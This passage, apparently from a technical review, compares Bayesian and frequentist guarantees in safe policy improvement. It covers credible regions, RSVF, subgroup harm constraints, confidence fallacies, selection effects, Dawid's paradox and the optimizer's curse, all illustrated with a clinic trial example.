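Credible regions are often much smaller than Hoeffding sets. In the earlier illustration with 3, 2 and 5 observed transitions, the Hoeffding radius was 1.05. A uniform prior gives the posterior Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), and with δ divided in the same way, a radius of about 0.6 is enough. The gain is larger when the prior is informative. In one of Petrik and Russell's tests, an inventory's level depends on demand, which their model treats as normally distributed with a known spread. Only the mean is unknown, so a few observations provide information about every possible next state. In this test, the credible regions gave much tighter bounds than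 the Hoeffding sets. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer moves against a current, the prior was uninformative and the improvement was slight.

Behzadian and colleagues also point out that, in large problems, a hierarchical prior can generalize between states even when the dataset is much smaller than the number of states. Such a prior links the unknowns in different states through shared parameters.

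### Smaller regions and tighter bounds

A credible region is still larger than the percentile criterion requires. It has to contain most of the plausible environments in every direction, including those where the policy does unexpectedly well, whereas a lower bound on return only has to exclude the environments where the policy does worst. In the 11-transition example, the poster uses a region of radius 0.8, which gives a bound of 2.1. A region of radius about 0.4 already contains 80% of the posterior and gives a bound of about 3.7, still far below the 5.2 that the quantile gives directly.

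Behzadian and colleagues reduce this waste by changing the region's shape. In their example, the three possible next states give rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). Uncertainty about the split between the first two states doesn't affect the return, so the region can be wide in that direction and narrow towards the third state. At 80% confidence, the ordinary region guarantees a return of −0.06 and the reshaped one 0.16. The exact bound is easy to calculate here because the return depends only on the probability of the third state, which has a Beta(1, 20) posterior. The 20% quantile of the return is 0.153. The reshaped region therefore recovers essentially the whole loss, and its small excess over the exact bound is presumably a sampling or rounding error.

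The same reshaping works with concentration inequalities. Behzadian and colleagues tested both versions at δ = 5% on five standard problems. They measured the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return in the posterior's average model, as a fraction of the size of that best return. A value of 0.25 means the guarantee falls short by a quarter, so lower is better.

| Problem | Credible region | Credible region, reshaped | Concentration set | Concentration set, reshaped |
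|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian guarantees are higher in every row, but before reshaping, the difference is small in four of the five rows. Reshaping reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.8 for credible regions and 1.6 for concentration sets. A fair comparison must also account for the prior, which the credible bounds depend on. In RiverSwim, for example, the prior rules out some transitions in advance.

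Lobo and colleagues use percentiles of posterior draws instead of an explicit region. For each state-action pair, their algorithm computes the expected immediate reward plus discounted next-state value under each posterior draw, then takes a low percentile across the draws. It picks the action with the highest percentile in each state and repeats until the values settle. If the percentile is set at δ/S, the posterior probability that the values computed for any given policy are below its true values in every state is at least 1 − δ.

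They also show how wasteful credible regions become as the number of states grows. With a lot of data, the posterior is approximately normal, and in at least one direction any credible region is larger than the set implied by the percentile calculation by a factor of

> √( χ² quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom ) / z

where both quantiles are taken at the same confidence level. At 95%, the factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and 6.7 for 100.

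In their tests, a method's score is the 5th percentile of expected return over held-out draws from the posterior, so every method is judged by the Bayesian criterion. Being safe in environments that are implausible under the posterior does not raise a Hoeffding policy's score. In the inventory test at δ = 5%, the percentile method scored 458, a reshaped credible region 454, an ordinary credible region 370 and a Hoeffding set 0. In the larger of two pest-control problems, where all the scores are negative, the percentile method scored about −4,577, the reshaped region −5,408, the ordinary region −6,013 and the Hoeffding set −9,127. In RiverSwim, all the Bayesian methods based on percentiles or credible regions scored between 67 and 69, and the Hoeffding methods scored about 51.

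A Bayesian can also question whether to use the posterior to plan for a bad case. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares a policy that does best on average over the posterior with one that does best in the worst plausible environment. It proves that the worst-case policy loses more in one constructed case. With averaging, however, data on the ideal policy's own actions are no longer enough to ensure good results. A high average return also does not guarantee safety, since it allows a substantial chance of doing worse than the baseline.

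### Limiting the harm to subgroups

A policy can improve the average outcome while making some people worse off. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) uses a posterior to limit such harm. Jia and colleagues apply the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used during the Vietnam War to give each region a security score from 1 to 5. Air force commanders consulted the scores when choosing targets, and an earlier study had found the air strikes largely counterproductive. Jia and colleagues asked whether the data available at the time could have produced a better scoring rule.

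The existing rule was deterministic, so regions with identical indicators always got the same score. Importance sampling needs some record of alternative decisions, and there was none. A Bayesian model can extrapolate from regions with similar indicators, but the answer depends on the prior's assumption about similarity, which Jia and colleagues vary in simulations.

The risk measure is the share of the population in groups that would have a lower expected outcome under the new policy than under the baseline, where a group is everyone with the same observed characteristics. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a policy raises the expected outcome by 4 in one and lowers it by 2 in the other. The average improves by 1, but the risk is 50%. A policy that raises the expected outcome by 1 in both groups has the same average improvement and a risk of 0%.

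The true effects are unknown, so the method averages this share over the posterior and requires the average to be at most a chosen limit ε. Among the policies that meet the limit, it selects the one with the highest posterior expected outcome. Under this constraint, a group drawn at random has a probability of at most ε of being worse off.

The constraint is linear because an average of a share is simply a weighted sum of probabilities. Let r(x, k) be the posterior probability that decision k is worse than the baseline's decision for group x. The constraint is then

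> sum over groups x of ( share of x ) × r( x, decision for x ) ≤ ε

We can calculate every r(x, k) from posterior draws before evaluating any policy. Each group's decision then adds one known number to the sum, regardless of the decisions for the other groups. The percentile criterion cannot be split into a sum over groups in this way, because it concerns the probability of a single event that depends on all the decisions together.

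Jia and colleagues illustrate the effect with two groups. The benefit of treatment has a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 in the first group, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the second. The probability of harm is 15.9% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large, the risk of harm from treating everyone averages 8.0%. With a limit of 5%, the method treats only the second group, so the first group misses a larger but less certain benefit.

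A policy can satisfy a limit on this risk and still have a high probability of being worse than the baseline overall. Suppose a new policy changes the decision only for one group that makes up 5% of the population, and the change has a 40% probability of being harmful. The risk is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, which is below a limit of 5%. But the policy's average outcome differs from the baseline's only through that group, so the probability that it is worse overall is 40%. The method could still select it if the expected benefit were positive. A user who wants the usual safe policy improvement guarantee would have to add a separate constraint on the overall outcome.

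In the Vietnam application, the learned rules rated most regions as more secure than the original system did and gave more weight to economic and social factors than to military ones.

### How often credible statements are false

Credibility also has a frequency guarantee, but over different repetitions. Suppose each repetition draws an environment from the prior and then a dataset from that environment. If, after seeing each dataset, we make a statement about the environment only when the statement's posterior probability is at least 1 − δ, then in the long run at most a fraction δ of these statements are false, however we choose them.

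The proof rests on the fact that there are two ways to calculate the probability of an environment M together with a dataset D. It is the prior probability of M times the probability of D given M. By Bayes' rule, it is also the overall probability of D times the posterior probability of M given D. Using the second form,

> P( statement is false ) = sum over D of P(D) × P( statement about M is false | D )

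Every conditional probability on the right is at most δ, and the weights P(D) sum to 1. The total is therefore at most δ. (For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.)

The same argument applies if the sum covers only the datasets that led to approval and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. At most a fraction δ of the approved policies are therefore worse than the baseline, a limit that a coverage guarantee does not provide.

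Suppose the clinic in the running example were one of 21,000, each testing a different policy, with true success rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes. All 21 possible counts from 0 to 20 successes are then equally likely, so about 1,000 clinics see each count. The 3,000 or so with at least 18 successes approve their policies. Given the posterior risks of 2.71%, 0.56% and 0.06%, about 27 of the approved policies with 18 successes are worse than the baseline, as are about 6 of those with 19 and 1 of those with 20. That is about 33 bad policies out of 3,000, or 1.1%, which is below the 5% allowed.

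Petrik and Russell's single-decision test has the same structure, because they drew the true environments from the prior. At 95% confidence, their credible regions produced no violations, while RSVF, their method for fitting ambiguity sets to particular value functions, had a violation rate of about 5%. The absence of violations is another sign that a full credible region is too cautious.

This result guarantees only an average over environments, so the failure rate can be well above δ in some environments if it is low enough in others. For example, the clinic with the Beta(17, 5) prior uses a cutoff of 17, which approves a policy with a success rate just below 0.70 almost 10.7% of the time, even though at most 5% of its approvals would be wrong if success rates followed that prior. Most applications also have only one environment, which nobody drew from a known distribution, so repeated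 draws of environments are as hypothetical as the repeated datasets behind coverage.

Some methods use credible intervals to guide the search for decisions but get their frequency guarantee from somewhere else. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) considers a trial that chooses treatments one after another and must rarely do worse than standard care by more than a set tolerance. A Bayesian model gives a credible interval for each possible treatment's safety margin, the posterior mean plus or minus β standard deviations. These intervals determine which treatments the trial may try next. After too many violations, the algorithm increases β, which makes its choices more conservative.

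The algorithm can't observe how a patient would have done under standard care, so it uses conformal prediction to compute an upper limit on that outcome, based on the size of past prediction errors in separate calibration data. If the trial may violate the safety constraint 5% of the time and this limit fails 1% of the time, the algorithm aims for a violation rate of (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%. In tests on a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, violations stayed below the permitted rate. The posterior makes the search efficient, but the safety guarantee comes from the adjustment of β and the calibration data. The guarantee requires the calibration data to be representative of new cases, after reweighting if necessary.

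## What each promise says once the data are in

Before the 20 trials begin, the clinic in the running example can say that its lower bound will be at or below the policy's true success rate θ with probability at least 95%. After 18 successes the bound is 0.717, and the statement becomes 0.717 ≤ θ. Both sides are fixed numbers, so the statement is either true or false, and the 95% still describes the procedure rather than this statement.

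Neyman accepted this consequence. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) stress in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that the method's last step, stating that the unknown value lies within the limits, is a decision rather than a conclusion. They quote Neyman, who wrote in 1941 that statisticians "decide to behave as if we actually knew" that the statement is true, because people who always do this will rarely be wrong.

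A posterior probability, by contrast, is conditioned on the observed data. After 18 successes, the uniform prior gives a 97.3% probability that this policy's θ is at least 0.70. Morey and colleagues therefore call frequentist theory "pre-data" and Bayesian theory "post-data".

### Eighteen successes and twenty

The clinic approves the policy after either 18 or 20 successes and reports the same δ of 5% in both cases, although the posterior risk is 2.7% after 18 successes and 0.06% after 20.

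Under a coverage method, the exact 95% lower bound rises from 0.717 after 18 successes to 0.861 after 20, but the confidence stays at 95%. A frequentist can also report a p-value, the chance of at least this many successes if θ were 0.70, which is 3.5% for 18 successes and 0.08% for 20. But the clinic can't quote 0.08% as its false approval rate, because it would have approved the policy after 18 successes too. To get a rate that low, it would have had to set the cutoff at 20 before the trials.

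### The fundamental confidence fallacy

A procedure that is right 95% of the time does not necessarily give each result a 95% probability of being right. Morey and colleagues call the assumption that it does the fundamental confidence fallacy, and they illustrate it with a deliberately useless procedure. It draws two observations from a continuous population. If the first is larger, the interval contains every real number, and otherwise it is empty. The interval contains the population mean half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean.

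Suppose a clinic ignores its records, rolls a 20-sided die and approves the new policy on a 1. If the policy is worse than the baseline, this rule approves it 5% of the time in any environment, so it meets the coverage standard at δ = 5%, even though an approval provides no information about the policy. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* describes a similar construction by the statistician Debabrata Basu, a 95% confidence set computed from a random number unrelated to the unknown quantity.

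A frequentist can dismiss these procedures because they have no power to tell good policies from bad. But the same problem can arise with a bound that looks reasonable.

### Two measurements of one gain

Let θ now stand for a policy's gain, its true performance minus the baseline's. We have two independent measurements of the gain, each equally likely to fall anywhere within 5 units of θ. Morey and colleagues use the same model for a lost submarine. Two bubbles rise from random points along its 10-metre hull, and rescuers must use them to locate the hatch in the middle. They cite a version of this example from 1939.

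The smaller measurement is a lower bound on the gain θ. It is too high only if both measurements are above θ, and since each is above θ with probability 1/2, this happens with probability 1/4. The bound therefore has 75% confidence whatever θ is, and a rule that approves the policy when the bound is above zero has a false approval rate of at most 25%.

Now suppose we also look at the distance d between the measurements.

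1. Call the smaller measurement x. It cannot be below θ − 5. The larger one is x + d and cannot be above θ + 5, so x lies between θ − 5 and θ + 5 − d. This range has length 10 − d.
2. All pairs of measurements within the limits are equally likely, so for a given d, x is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.
3. The bound is correct when x is at or below θ. If d is at most 5, this covers the first 5 units of the range.

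The coverage for a given distance up to 5 is therefore

> 5 / (10 − d)

The coverage is 50% at d = 0 and 100% at d = 5. It stays at 100% for larger distances because the smaller measurement is then always below θ. The overall 75% is an average over the three quarters of datasets with a distance below 5, whose average coverage is two thirds, and the remaining quarter, whose coverage is 100%.

The table compares two datasets with the same bound. Its posterior risk uses a flat prior, under which all gains are equally plausible.

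| | Measurements 1 and 1.5 | Measurements 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% lower bound | 1 | 1 |
| Possible values of θ | −3.5 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Coverage at this distance | 53% | 100% |
| Posterior risk, flat prior | 37% | 0% |

The rule approves the policy in both cases, but 75% is the wrong figure for either dataset. In the second case, the policy is certain to be an improvement. In the first, the measurements are 0.5 apart. If the clinic repeated the measurements many times and kept only the pairs that were 0.5 apart, the bound would be correct in 53% of them. Frequencies alone are enough to show the difference between these two datasets, whereas distinguishing 18 successes from 20 in the 20-trial example required a prior.

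The effect can be even larger for two-sided intervals. The interval between the two measurements contains θ half the time overall, but only about 5% of the time when the measurements are 0.5 apart. The interval is narrowest when the data are least informative, so it misleads a reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of precision.

### Recognisable subsets

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who opposed Neyman on this point for decades, held that a probability statement is sound only if nobody can recognise a subset of cases with a different probability. He used this standard to criticise an accepted test for comparing two averages. Casella recounts that the test's error rate was above its stated level when the two samples happened to have equal variances.

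Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, developed the idea into objective criteria for judging confidence statements after the data are in. These criteria are usually explained with a bet. Suppose the statistician in the two-measurement example sells tickets that pay $1 if the bound is wrong, at 25 cents each to match the stated 75% confidence. A gambler buys a ticket only when the measurements are less than 10/3 apart, because coverage is below 75% in those cases. This happens in five ninths of datasets, and the bound is wrong in 40% of those. The gambler makes an average profit of 15 cents a ticket without knowing anything about θ.

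In the later terminology that Casella uses, these datasets form a negatively biased relevant subset. For every possible θ, coverage within such a subset is below the stated level by at least some fixed margin, which here is 15 percentage points.

The condition "for every possible θ" is essential. Among the datasets that lead to approval in the 20-trial example, the lower bound is always wrong if θ is 0.65, since approval requires a bound above 0.70. But if θ is 0.95, the bound is always correct, because it is at most 0.861, even with 20 successes. A gambler who bets against the bound after every approval would win in the first environment and lose in the second, so the approved datasets are not a relevant subset.

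Many standard methods don't have this weakness. Robinson (1976) proved that the usual Student's t intervals have no negatively biased relevant subsets, so no strategy of betting against them is profitable for every possible value of the unknowns. They still have smaller defects. According to Casella, the t interval's coverage is above its stated level by a fixed margin among datasets compatible with an average of zero. Its coverage is therefore below the stated level among datasets in which a test finds an effect, which are usually the ones people act on, although the shortfall can be arbitrarily small. These results are for normally distributed data, so they may not hold for importance-weighted returns with a long upper tail.

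This kind of betting can't succeed against posterior probabilities from a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1. Given any dataset, a bet at the posterior odds has zero expected profit under the posterior, so its expected profit is also zero when averaged over all datasets and over environments drawn from the prior. If the bet were profitable in every environment, that average would be positive. This argument rules out only bets that are profitable in every environment, so someone who knows that the prior is wrong can still make money.

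### How frequentists reply

Morey and colleagues see only two general ways to avoid contradictions from relevant subsets. One is to refuse, as Neyman did, to give any probability for a particular interval, and the other is to always condition on the observed data, as Bayesians do. Many frequentists prefer to condition on part of the data. The distance d is ancillary, meaning that its distribution is the same whatever θ is, because shifting θ moves both measurements equally. On its own, d therefore carries no information about the gain, but it indicates how informative the measurements are.

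Conditioning on d leads to a better-behaved bound. For a given d, the smaller measurement x is spread evenly over a range that starts at θ − 5 and has length 10 − d, so it falls within the first three quarters of that range 75% of the time. Rearranging gives the lower bound

> x − 2.5 + 0.75d

which is correct in 75% of datasets at every distance. With measurements 1 and 1.5 it is about −1.1, so the clinic rejects the policy. With measurements 1 and 7 it is 3, and the clinic approves. A Bayesian with a flat prior would use the same bound, but the derivation needs no prior.

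The same approach works for sample sizes. Suppose staffing alone determines whether 10 or 1,000 patients try a treatment, and the two are equally likely. A bound that is correct 91% of the time with 10 patients and 99% of the time with 1,000 has an overall coverage of 95%. A clinic that ended up with 10 patients should quote 91%, or use a bound that reaches 95% at each sample size separately. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound, because its margin depends on the actual number of patients. In problems with many steps, the number of visits to a state depends on the transition probabilities that the clinic is trying to learn, so conditioning on the counts is harder to justify.

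Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, generalizes this by treating "the bound is correct" as an event to forecast and scoring each forecast by its squared error. The stated confidence level is the best forecast that ignores the data. A forecast that uses a feature of the data can do better if the coverage for each value of that feature does not depend on θ. In the two-measurement example, the average squared error is 0.25 for always forecasting 100%, 0.188 for always forecasting 75%, and 0.153 for a forecast based on the distance. In Lee's simulation of the submarine example, the error for the 50% interval between the bubbles fell from 0.25 to about 0.12 when the forecast took the interval's width into account.

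If there is no suitable feature, Lee keeps the stated level. Any other forecast would be better for some values of θ and worse for others, and choosing between them would require a prior. The 20 trials have no suitable feature, because the order of the successes has no bearing on whether the bound is correct and the number of successes depends heavily on θ. Lee's rule therefore keeps the confidence at 95% after either 18 or 20 successes, although the posterior risk differs between the two by a factor of almost 50.

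Partial conditioning has no general method for choosing what to condition on. Casella quotes an example in which Basu found that conditioning on an ancillary feature gave a "totally unacceptable" set of comparison cases. Conditioning on the entire dataset makes the probability 0 or 1 again.

Different valid 75% procedures can also give different bounds for the same data. With measurements 1 and 1.5, the simple bound is 1 and the adjusted bound is about −1.1. If each bound had a 75% probability of being correct for these data, gains between −1.1 and 1 would have zero probability, even though they fit the measurements as well as any other gains from −3.5 to 6. Fisher warned of such contradictions in 1934. Lee answers a similar puzzle by treating two procedures used together as a new procedure with its own coverage. In this example, θ lies between the two bounds in one sixth of all datasets.

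Other frequentists defend the unconditional guarantee on the grounds that a regulator who approves thousands of policies may care more about the total number of mistakes than about how they are distributed among datasets. On that measure, the better bound depends on the true gain. Both rules approve a policy with no gain 25% of the time. If the true gain is 2.5, the adjusted rule approves the policy 67% of the time and the simple rule 56%. If the gain is 5, the adjusted rule approves it 92% of the time and the simple rule always does. Morey and colleagues report a similar result for the submarine. Among their procedures, only the Bayesian interval is correct 50% of the time at every distance, but another procedure is better at excluding wrong locations, which is the usual frequentist measure of quality. They see this as a reason to distrust that measure, at least for drawing conclusions from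 a particular dataset.

The statistician Bickel suggests a more pragmatic position, in which a decision maker treats the stated confidence as fair betting odds for the observed interval and ignores recognisable subsets. Bickel excludes intervals that are pathological or very conservative, or that fail to reflect important information. This presumably rules out the simple bound in the two-measurement example, because it ignores the distance, and the concentration bound that never failed in 100,000 simulated samples, because 95% greatly understates how often that bound is correct.

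Frequentists can also point out that the posterior depends on a prior that others may reject. For measurements of 1 and 1.5, the flat prior gives a posterior risk of 37%, but a prior that is flat up to a gain of 2 and zero above it gives 64%.

### "A statement about our belief"

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues wrote that calling a policy safe is "a statement about our belief" and "not a statement about the policy itself". *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which describes work at Adobe on systems that choose advertisements and other recommendations, repeats the remark word for word.

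The second half of the remark is right, because the same policy can count as safe given one dataset and not given another, although its true performance is the same. The first half goes further than the method allows, because a coverage guarantee does not determine how strongly anyone should believe that the policy returned this time is safe. Neyman took the opposite view in 1941, in a passage quoted by Morey and colleagues, describing the use of confidence intervals as "devoid of any 'belief'" about the unknown value.

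Perhaps Thomas and colleagues only meant that the user is entitled to act as if the policy were safe, which would be close to Neyman's view. But a manager who hears that a new policy is safe "with 95% confidence" will probably understand that there is a 5% risk that it is unsafe. The guarantee does not support this reading, even when all we know about the data is that the algorithm returned a policy, because the 95% includes datasets for which it returns none. If an algorithm with δ = 5% returns a policy for only 4% of datasets, every one of those policies could be bad without violating the guarantee. In the 20-trial example, a policy with a success rate just below 0.70 passes about 3.5% of the time, and all of those approvals are mistakes.

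Neither the frequentist nor the Bayesian δ is the share of approved policies that are worse than the baseline. A medical test shows why a low error rate doesn't determine that share. In *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) considers a rapid flu test that detects 75% of cases and gives a false positive for 2% of people without flu. If 10% of the patients tested have flu, about 19% of the positive results are wrong.

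Lee uses the example to argue against the rule that, once a result is in, one can say only that it is right or wrong. A doctor who followed that rule could not tell a patient with a positive test that she has an 81% chance of having flu. The argument is persuasive for flu, but the 81% depends on the 10% prevalence, which serves as a prior. Doctors can estimate prevalence from other patients, whereas a clinic seldom knows what proportion of new treatment policies are improvements.

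That proportion makes a large difference. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run the 20-trial test on a different policy. In 900 of them, the policy's success rate is just below the baseline's 0.70, and in the other 100 it is 0.90. Using the cutoff of 18, the clinics approve about 32 of the bad policies and 68 of the good ones. Almost a third of the approved policies are worse than the baseline, although the rule's false approval rate is only 3.5%.

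## Choosing the policy from the same data

So far the clinic has tested one policy, chosen in advance. Most algorithms for safe policy improvement search through many policies and propose the one that looks best on the logged data. For a frequentist, this search raises the risk of a false approval unless the method corrects for it. A Bayesian sees no need for a correction, because the posterior already conditions on all the data that guided the search.

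### Ten candidates

Suppose the clinic tries ten policies, each 20 times on different patients. It adopts the policy with the most successes if that policy has at least 18, and breaks ties at random. Suppose also that all ten have true success rates just below the baseline's 0.70. Each has a 3.5% chance of reaching 18 successes, so the chance that at least one does is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0355)¹⁰ ≈ 30%

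Every one of these approvals is a mistake. With 50 such candidates, the chance is 84%.

A Bayesian might give the ten success rates independent uniform priors. If the winning policy has 18 successes, its posterior risk is then 2.7%, the same as if the clinic had tried no other policy.

1. Once the counts are in, everyone knows which policy won. If it was policy 7, "the winner is worse than the baseline" and "policy 7 is worse than the baseline" are the same statement and have the same posterior probability.
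2. Under independent priors, the other nine counts carry no information about policy 7. Its posterior depends only on its own 18 successes.

Step 1 is valid for any prior. Step 2 assumes that the success rates are unrelated, which is much easier to dispute.

The 30% and the 2.7% do not contradict each other. The frequentist holds the ten success rates fixed and repeats the trials, so the winner may be policy 7 in one repetition and policy 2 in the next, depending on which had the luckiest run. The Bayesian holds the observed counts fixed, so the winner stays the same and only its success rate is uncertain.

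The two calculations also describe different populations of clinics. Suppose 1,000 clinics each test ten policies whose success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. About 786 of them find a policy with at least 18 successes and adopt it, and only about 6 of those policies are worse than the baseline. That is 0.7%, compared with 1.1% when each clinic tested one policy, because more of the adopted policies have 19 or 20 successes. If instead all the policies at all 1,000 clinics are just below 0.70, about 303 clinics adopt one, and all 303 adopted policies are worse than the baseline. A coverage guarantee has to hold in this case too, even though the uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion, to all ten rates at a clinic lying between 0.65 and 0.70.

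The frequentist can restore the guarantee with a stricter cutoff. A cutoff of 19 still allows false approvals in 7.4% of datasets, so the clinic has to require 20 successes out of 20. A policy with a success rate of 0.90 does that only 12% of the time, whereas it meets a cutoff of 18 in 68% of datasets. A held-out test, like the one in High Confidence Policy Improvement, loses less power here. The clinic picks the leader using the first ten trials of each policy, then tests only the leader on its other ten. The leader must succeed in all ten, which a policy below 0.70 does at most 2.8% of the time and a policy at 0.90 does 35% of the time. The remaining option is a bound that holds for all policies at once, such as the one from the Hoeffding sets.

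### RSVF: protecting one value function

A Bayesian needs a guarantee only for the policy that the search returned, and this can make the bound tighter. Petrik and Russell use this in RSVF, which stands for "robustification with sensible value functions". A value function lists the expected return from each state. Call it v, and let p* be the true probabilities of the next state after a given state and action, so that p*·v is the expected value of the next state. A credible region for p* guarantees that

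> P over M [ worst-case p·v ≤ p*·v, for all v | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

whereas RSVF requires only that

> for all v: P over M [ worst-case p·v ≤ p*·v | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

(With several state-action pairs, δ is again divided by their number.) When "for all v" is inside the brackets, an environment counts as a failure if the bound is wrong for even one value function. When it is outside, the bound can be wrong in a different 5% of environments for each value function. This weaker condition is sufficient because the planner ends up using only one value function, which is a known constant given the data.

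In the earlier example with 3, 2 and 5 observed transitions, suppose only the third state has value, so that v = (0, 0, 1) and p*·v is the probability of reaching that state. Its posterior mean is 0.46. The credible region, with its radius of about 0.6, allows the probability to fall to about 0.16. At the same confidence, the posterior for this one probability gives a tighter lower bound of 0.22.

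The value function and the ambiguity sets depend on each other. RSVF deals with this circularity by trial and error.

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function.
2. For every state-action pair and every v on the list, use posterior draws to find the level that p*·v reaches with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA).
3. Build the smallest ambiguity sets whose worst case is at or below these levels.
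4. Plan against the sets. If they are also safe for the value function that results, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never end, so the implementation switches to ordinary credible regions after 100 rounds.

Petrik and Russell warn that RSVF "does not work when frequentist guarantees are required". Across repeated datasets, the computed value function varies with the sampling errors in the sets. If a valuable state looks easier to reach in the data than it is, the planner tends to choose policies that rely on reaching it, and the bounds for those policies are the most likely to be too high.

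In the single-decision test, RSVF's violation rate reached the allowed 5%, while the credible regions and Hoeffding sets had no violations because their guarantees also hold for value functions that the planner never uses. However, the test involved no search, because the value function was known in advance and there was only one action.

They also tested two full decision problems, RiverSwim and a model of population control, in which RSVF did have to choose a policy. RSVF's bounds were tighter than those of the credible regions, but no robust method had any violations, so even RSVF was too cautious. The percentile method of Lobo and colleagues applies the same idea, because in effect it plans against a set that changes with the current value function.

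### Dawid's selection paradox

RSVF relies on the fact that the posterior is the same whether someone chose the policy before or after seeing the data. In a 1994 paper, the statistician Philip Dawid found this logically sound but hard to accept. His example was an agricultural trial in which the experimenter picks the variety with the highest average yield. The standard Bayesian analysis applies the same discount to every variety, however many there were, even though it seems natural to discount the winner's result because it won. Dawid traced the problem to the usual priors, which have what he called "an unreasonable determinism property".

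*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) demonstrates the effect with a simulation of drug screening. The true effects of ten drugs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds noise with variance 4. By Bayes' rule, the expected true effect of each drug is 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of its measured effect. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The slope of true effect against measured effect was 0.19 for the drugs picked at random and 0.20 for those with the highest measurements. In both groups, a measurement of 3 corresponded to an expected true effect of about 0.6.

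Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why the other nine drugs don't matter. Someone who knows the exact distribution of true effects already knows as much about drugs in general as if they had measured thousands of them with enormous samples, so nine more noisy measurements add nothing.

The argument doesn't apply to every kind of selection. Suppose the clinic runs one policy 200 times, splits the trials into ten batches of 20, and reports only the best batch. All ten batches come from the same policy, so the 180 unreported trials are also evidence about its success rate. A Bayesian who knows how the clinic chose the batch must account for the selection.

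### Letting the candidates inform each other

Ten candidate policies from the same search often have a lot in common, and independent priors don't account for this. Senn's alternative is a hierarchical prior, in which the drugs belong to a class with an unknown average effect. Measuring one drug then also gives evidence about the class, and therefore about the other drugs.

The same approach can reverse the clinic's decision. Suppose the winner has 18 successes and 2 failures, and the other nine policies average 14 successes, which suggests that policies of this type succeed about 70% of the time. As a simplification, give the winner a Beta(14, 6) prior, which has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The posterior is then Beta(32, 8) and the posterior risk is 6.6%, so the clinic rejects the policy. If the policies are more alike, with a prior standard deviation of 0.05, the winner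 is more likely to have been lucky, and the posterior risk rises to about 18%.

A hierarchical prior can raise the estimate as well as lower it. In one of Senn's examples, the noise variance is 0.5, the best drug measures 3 and the others average 1. With independent priors, the estimate for the best drug is 2. For ten drugs, Senn's formula gives 1.65 if a fifth of the prior variance is between drugs of the same class, 2 if half of it is, and 2.13 if four fifths is. The estimate can rise because the other drugs' average of 1 is above the prior mean of 0, which suggests a good class. Senn finds it disturbing that this fraction doesn't matter with one drug but may be crucial once there is a second, even though data from a single class may provide little information about it.

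Having many past experiments provides more data to learn from. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) combines a spread shared by all online experiments with a separate adjustment for each one, so the model can shrink some estimates more than others.

### Conditioning on having been selected

Other Bayesians change how they update on the data. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) fixes the true value and keeps only the datasets with a positive measurement. Ordinary 90% credible intervals then have very poor coverage when the true value is low. The paper proposes using only the information that remains after conditioning on selection. This is equivalent to dividing the prior by the probability of selection, which gives more weight to true values that rarely lead to selection.

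The correction can be large. In an example from *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), the adjustment changes the 95% credible interval for a selected measurement of 3.40 from [1.44, 5.36] to [−0.04, 4.64].

In the running example, suppose the clinic hears about a policy only if it had at least 18 successes in 20 trials. If the clinic adjusts for this by taking a count of at least 18 as given, then 18 is the worst result it could have heard about. Starting from the uniform prior, the posterior risk is 81% with this adjustment, compared with 2.7% without it and 70% before any trials. The adjustment discards the main evidence in the policy's favour, which is that the policy had at least 18 successes.

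The appropriate figure depends on what varies between repetitions. If success rates vary across policies as the prior describes, selecting high counts also tends to select better policies, and the 2.7% is correct. If the success rate is fixed and only the trials vary, selecting high counts only selects lucky trials.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have a related problem, which Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose an executive estimates the value of several options without bias and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

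*Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers a choice among three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the true value of the option with the highest estimate is on average 0.85 below that estimate. If their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the shortfall is only 0.07. The curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly equal, as in the clinic's ten-candidate example. It also grows with the number of options. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a shortfall of about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options.

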